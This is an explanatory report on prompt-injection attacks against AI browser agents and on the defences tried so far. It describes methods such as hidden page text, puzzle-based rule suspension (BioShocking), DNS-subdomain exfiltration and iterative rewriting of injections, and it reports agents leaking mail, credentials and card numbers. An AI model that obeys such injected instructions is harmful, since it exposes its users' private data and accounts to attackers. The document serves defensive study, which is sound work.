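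MITRE counts two other attacks as incidents even though they failed, which gives this argument some support. It classifies malware called Skynet as an incident because the unknown author included a prompt injection against AI malware detectors. The injection failed on every model that the security company Check Point tried. In the other attack, a hacker slipped destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, but a syntax error kept them from running.

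AML.T0078 describes gaining access, which requires an agent to visit the hostile page. Like ATT&CK, ATLAS lists preparing the page separately, as Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079), and all four case studies include that step too. Zscaler's evidence proves that criminals have prepared such pages, but not that any agent outside a test has opened one of them.

"Demonstrated" was therefore still a defensible label in July 2026, though probably a cautious one. Pages like these appear in search results, so at least one working agent has very likely loaded one. The advertisement case may come closest to providing the missing evidence, because an AI reviewer opens the advertiser's page as part of the review. There would be a strong case for "Realized" if a log showed that a deployed reviewer had read such a page and approved the advertisement because of it.

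## AI browsers and the defences tried so far

The same-origin policy doesn't stop a person from copying text from one site and pasting it into another. More capable AI browsers give their agents much the same access as a person has, so an attacker can use a malicious page to make the agent copy data from one site to another.

### How data crosses between sites

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security firm published in January 2026, divides the setting of an AI browser into four trust zones:

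- The chat context holds the conversation and whatever the agent has read.
- Third-party servers usually run the model, so data sent to them leaves the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the separate websites, each with its own private data about the user.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages.

In the hotel example, the hidden text passes from the external network into the chat context. The agent then brings the user's mail into the same context from a browsing origin and sends it out by forwarding the messages. If the agent could read pages but couldn't access mail or send anything, the worst result would be a wrong answer. For example, Trail of Bits got an agent to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon.

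Data can also move from the chat context into a website. One test page got the agent to open a login link, which silently signed the user in to an account the researchers controlled. Anything private the user then entered would have gone into that account.

Restricting an agent to a list of approved addresses didn't reliably stop it from leaking data. Researchers at Trail of Bits had an agent request a non-existent subdomain of Wikipedia, an approved site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. The request triggered an unencrypted DNS lookup, and anyone who could watch that lookup could read the data. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it tested because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

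### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, do name the seven products they tested in January and February 2026. They used pages with embedded frames. A frame is a window within a page that can show content from another site, and many advertisements appear in one. The last column gives the vendors' responses as reported in the paper.

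| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Acknowledged it |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No reply |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No reply |
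| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | Acknowledged it |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | Acknowledged it |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No reply |

Four of the seven could therefore read across sites within a page. To steal data, an attacker would also need the agent to follow a hostile instruction and send the data somewhere. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the whole attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where a page took content from a frame inside it and a frame took content from the page around it. The second is more worrying because the frame could be a hostile advertisement, whereas the first is limited by the fact that sites with private data often refuse to appear inside other pages.

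Chrome, Claude and Comet refused the simple instructions on the test pages. The researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated ones, so the refusals are weak evidence of how those agents would handle a determined attacker. The researchers write that OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Perplexity also declined it, according to a later account from the University of Washington. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the study through gifts.

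### The BioShocking test

In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that six products had failed a test by the security company LayerX. The six were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and the Claude extension. LayerX called the attack BioShocking, after a video game. A web page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to treat the usual rules as suspended. The last step sent the agent to the user's GitHub repository, where it copied login credentials from a harmless test file and passed them to the researchers.

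LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three vendors didn't respond. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* dates LayerX's reports to October 2025, so the vendors had had about eight months to act. LayerX sells browser security to companies, including a product for Atlas that TechIntelPro covered, and it profits from alarm about AI browsers. Its test shows that the game worked at least once on each product but doesn't give a success rate.

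### Training models to resist

Developers train models to treat page content as information and to take orders only from the user. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this training works against injections from real websites. The researchers, who work at Perplexity, Comet's developer, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automated filters picked out about 1.1 million suspicious pages, and three models judged that 58,036 of those contained an instruction meant to divert an agent.

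Zscaler didn't show that any agent outside a test had opened the scam pages it found. The pages in Chen and colleagues' study did reach an agent in ordinary use, but the study doesn't report how often the agent followed the injected instructions. The pages were also selected by filters for looking suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are on the web.

In a sandbox, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. A program then rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. Attackers usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds to a failed injection, but they can refine their injections on a copy of the same product.

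The better models usually resisted the most serious attacks. When the goal was to change files, messages or other data, rewritten injections succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. The injections succeeded much more often when the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer.

The same model can also be safer in one product than in another. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses, the software that shows pages to a model and turns its replies into clicks. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. These figures cover harmful requests from users and deceptive page designs as well as injections. Attacks that failed only because the agent couldn't operate the page didn't count as resisted.

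Agent-E passes the user's request through one model before another plans the steps, and the planner could mistake a page's instruction for part of the plan. The researchers made a simple change to the harness by also giving the planner the user's original words. The planner then stopped 44% of the attacks that reached it, up from 19%. Most of the models in this study are now old, so the absolute rates may not describe current products. Two commercial agents did better than most of the open-source ones, but injections still succeeded 14% of the time against Gemini Computer Use and 17% against Claude Computer Use.

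Some of the test pages contained no injected instruction, so training a model to recognise hostile commands doesn't help much against them. A form for choosing courses, for instance, had a field for a credit card number, which an agent might fill in because it seemed part of the task. Such pages worked about as well as injections on some harnesses. In a related test, Skyvern 1.0 refused to put a card number into a job application, but it didn't detect that it had submitted the form and kept trying again. After several attempts, it entered the number.

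### Detectors that screen pages

A detector checks a page for injections before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so it would learn to recognise the injection rather than the kind of site it came from. On pages in their original HTML, it missed about 2% of injections and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On the same pages converted to Markdown, it missed about 6% and flagged 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model, missed about 3.5% of injections in the HTML pages but flagged 14% of the clean ones.

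Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because most pages are clean. If an agent reads 10,000 pages and ten contain an injection, the small detector would probably catch all ten but also flag about 135 harmless pages. Blocking every flagged page could deprive the agent of pages it needs, and if the agent asks the user instead, nearly every warning will be false.

The detector may also do worse on other pages, since Chen and colleagues tested it on pages from the collection they had used to train it. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five other detectors, including an earlier one from Perplexity, on their own pages. The Perplexity detector missed 41% to 64% of the injected pages, depending on which site the pages imitated. Two others missed almost none, but flagged up to 47% of the clean pages on some sites.

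Chen and colleagues found that an agent's model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one and still follow it during a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in a separate test. A detector therefore must be able to withhold a page from the agent.

Detectors also can't stop an attack that needs no hostile text, such as the forged requests that Lee and colleagues sent to agents through a compromised browser process.

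### Limits on what the agent may reach

A hostile page can't make an agent forward the user's mail if the agent has no access to it. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts. In the hotel example, it could still compare the hotels. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Of the seven browsers they tested, Firefox restricts its agent the most. The agent receives a page's text only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, and it can't act on the page.

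Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that holds none of the user's logins. This would have prevented the attacks in its tests from reading private accounts, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But the agent could no longer rebook a flight or answer an email unless the user logged in again in the separate browser. The conversation would also remain exposed, including anything private the user had typed into it.

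Google takes a more flexible approach in Chrome, where the agent is supposed to reach only sites related to the current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

A harness can also limit how much of each page the model receives. Agent-E extracts the parts that seem relevant to the task, which can remove hidden text. When Wu and colleagues switched this filter off, the share of attacks stopped at that stage fell only from 57% to 51%.

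### Isolation between sites

Trail of Bits also proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that had read nothing could visit any site. Once it had read one site, it could send requests only to that site. After reading several, it could send none, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced it. This would stop most cross-site theft, but applied strictly, it would also prevent an agent from comparing hotels on different sites, since it could not open the second site after reading the first.

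Wang and colleagues built a less restrictive version called SOPGuard. It records which site each piece of information came from and checks that record when the agent is about to type something into a page. If the text came from a different site, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user. In the Comet attack, it would probably have paused when the agent tried to post an email address and a login code from other sites as a Reddit comment.

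They also measured how often agents leak data without such a check. The agent first handled private information on one site, then visited another where injected text instructed it to disclose that information. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the exact information in 99 of 150 runs. In another test, the open-source browser BrowserOS summarised a page containing a frame from a second site, then typed the summary into the outer page. It copied private data from the frame every time, although there was no attacker. Earlier benchmarks such as WASP, from 2025, could not reveal such leaks because they kept each ordinary task within one website.

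With SOPGuard, BrowserOS made none of these transfers without asking. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. SOPGuard's weak point is that it relies on the agent's own model to identify where a summary or calculation came from. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 were nearly always right, but GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes. Injections written to confuse this step succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones. The published design concentrates on text the agent types or fills in, so a complete version would also have to check for data hidden in the addresses the agent opens.

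SOPGuard can't stop leaks that happen within one site. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message on Instagram that made an agent collect a user's contacts or other messages. If the agent then sent them to the attacker in an Instagram chat, the data would never leave Instagram, so SOPGuard wouldn't detect the leak.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue from cases like this that separating sites is the wrong goal. It misses theft within a site, and it interferes with useful work across sites. Their system, from a team mostly at Microsoft, tracks who wrote each part of a page and who may read it. It works roughly as follows:

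1. The user lists the sites they trust, and keeps accounts only on those.
2. The operators of those sites label each part of a page. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, customer reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop.
3. SPIDES replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders before the agent sees the page. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text and summarise it, but the summary stays hidden too.
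4. If the agent asks to see untrusted text, SPIDES lets it. From then on, the agent needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a trusted site, or to send private data to a site not cleared to read it.

In a worst-case test, the attacker could choose the model's reply whenever untrusted text reached a model. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard. Those rates overstate the risk to SOPGuard's users because real models resist some injections and the test included many attacks that SOPGuard was not designed to stop.

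SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, it did better than an unprotected agent because hiding passwords and similar material avoided some refusals by the model's safety filters. The larger obstacle is getting websites to add the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. A site that labels its pages wrongly could expose its users. They leave attacks on the browser itself to other defences.

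### Asking the user

SOPGuard and SPIDES both ask a person to decide difficult cases. In the tests by Zverev and colleagues, SOPGuard asked roughly once for every five completed tasks, while SPIDES asked nearly twice per task. In both sets of tests, a risky action was counted as stopped if the system paused for approval. Zverev and colleagues assumed that the user could always tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

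Real users are less reliable. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people often overlook security warnings, and that frequent requests lead them to approve without reading. The wording of the request also matters. Cursor asked its user to approve an encoded command, whereas SOPGuard names the two sites involved. Someone who had asked for a summary of a Reddit thread would have a fair chance of noticing that the agent was about to post text from Gmail there.

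Vendors can also ask the user for permission earlier or have the user watch the agent work. LayerX wants browsers to request permission before the agent reads from a logged-in account. This would have interrupted the BioShocking attack, but it would also interrupt much normal use. Atlas has a Watch Mode meant to keep the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites, but watching takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

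### Better models or a different design

Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that most developers of these browsers concentrate on preventing prompt injection. This approach is attractive because a better model or detector works on every website without anyone's cooperation and rarely interrupts the user. It has also made progress. Rewritten injections that aimed to change data succeeded on 59% of tasks against the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8% against Sonnet 5.

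They object that these defences only change the odds, and note that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection within the model is impossible. An attack that works on one agent in 200 would still succeed about 50 times if 10,000 agents visited the page. When an attack works, the browser's design determines whether the attacker can only make the agent write a misleading summary or can read the user's mail. OpenAI's reason for declining their report therefore misses part of the problem. An attacker does need a working injection, but after that Atlas had very little to stop them.

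For preventing theft and unwanted actions, the evidence favours limits built into the system's design. These limits still work when the model fails, and they also catch leaks that involve no injection. They depend on conditions such as correct labels and an uncompromised browser, but an attacker can't get around them just by rewording a page.

These limits protect much less against false answers. In the kettle example, SPIDES would stop the hidden line from placing an order, but the second model would still read the reviews and could pass a dishonest recommendation to the shopper. The main protection against false answers is better models and detectors, which still need more improvement here. Rewritten injections meant only to change the answer succeeded on 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5.

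### What MITRE recommends

A May 2026 copy of MITRE's ATLAS entry for AML.T0078 listed no mitigations. Release 2026.07 links the technique to Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), which covers filters, rules and classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

Guardrails are a sensible first layer, but they share the weaknesses of the detectors described above, and a filter on incoming pages gives no protection against an injection it has missed. MITRE recommends a sandbox against the older attack. The closest equivalents for an AI browser are controls on moving data between sites and a separate browser without the user's logins.
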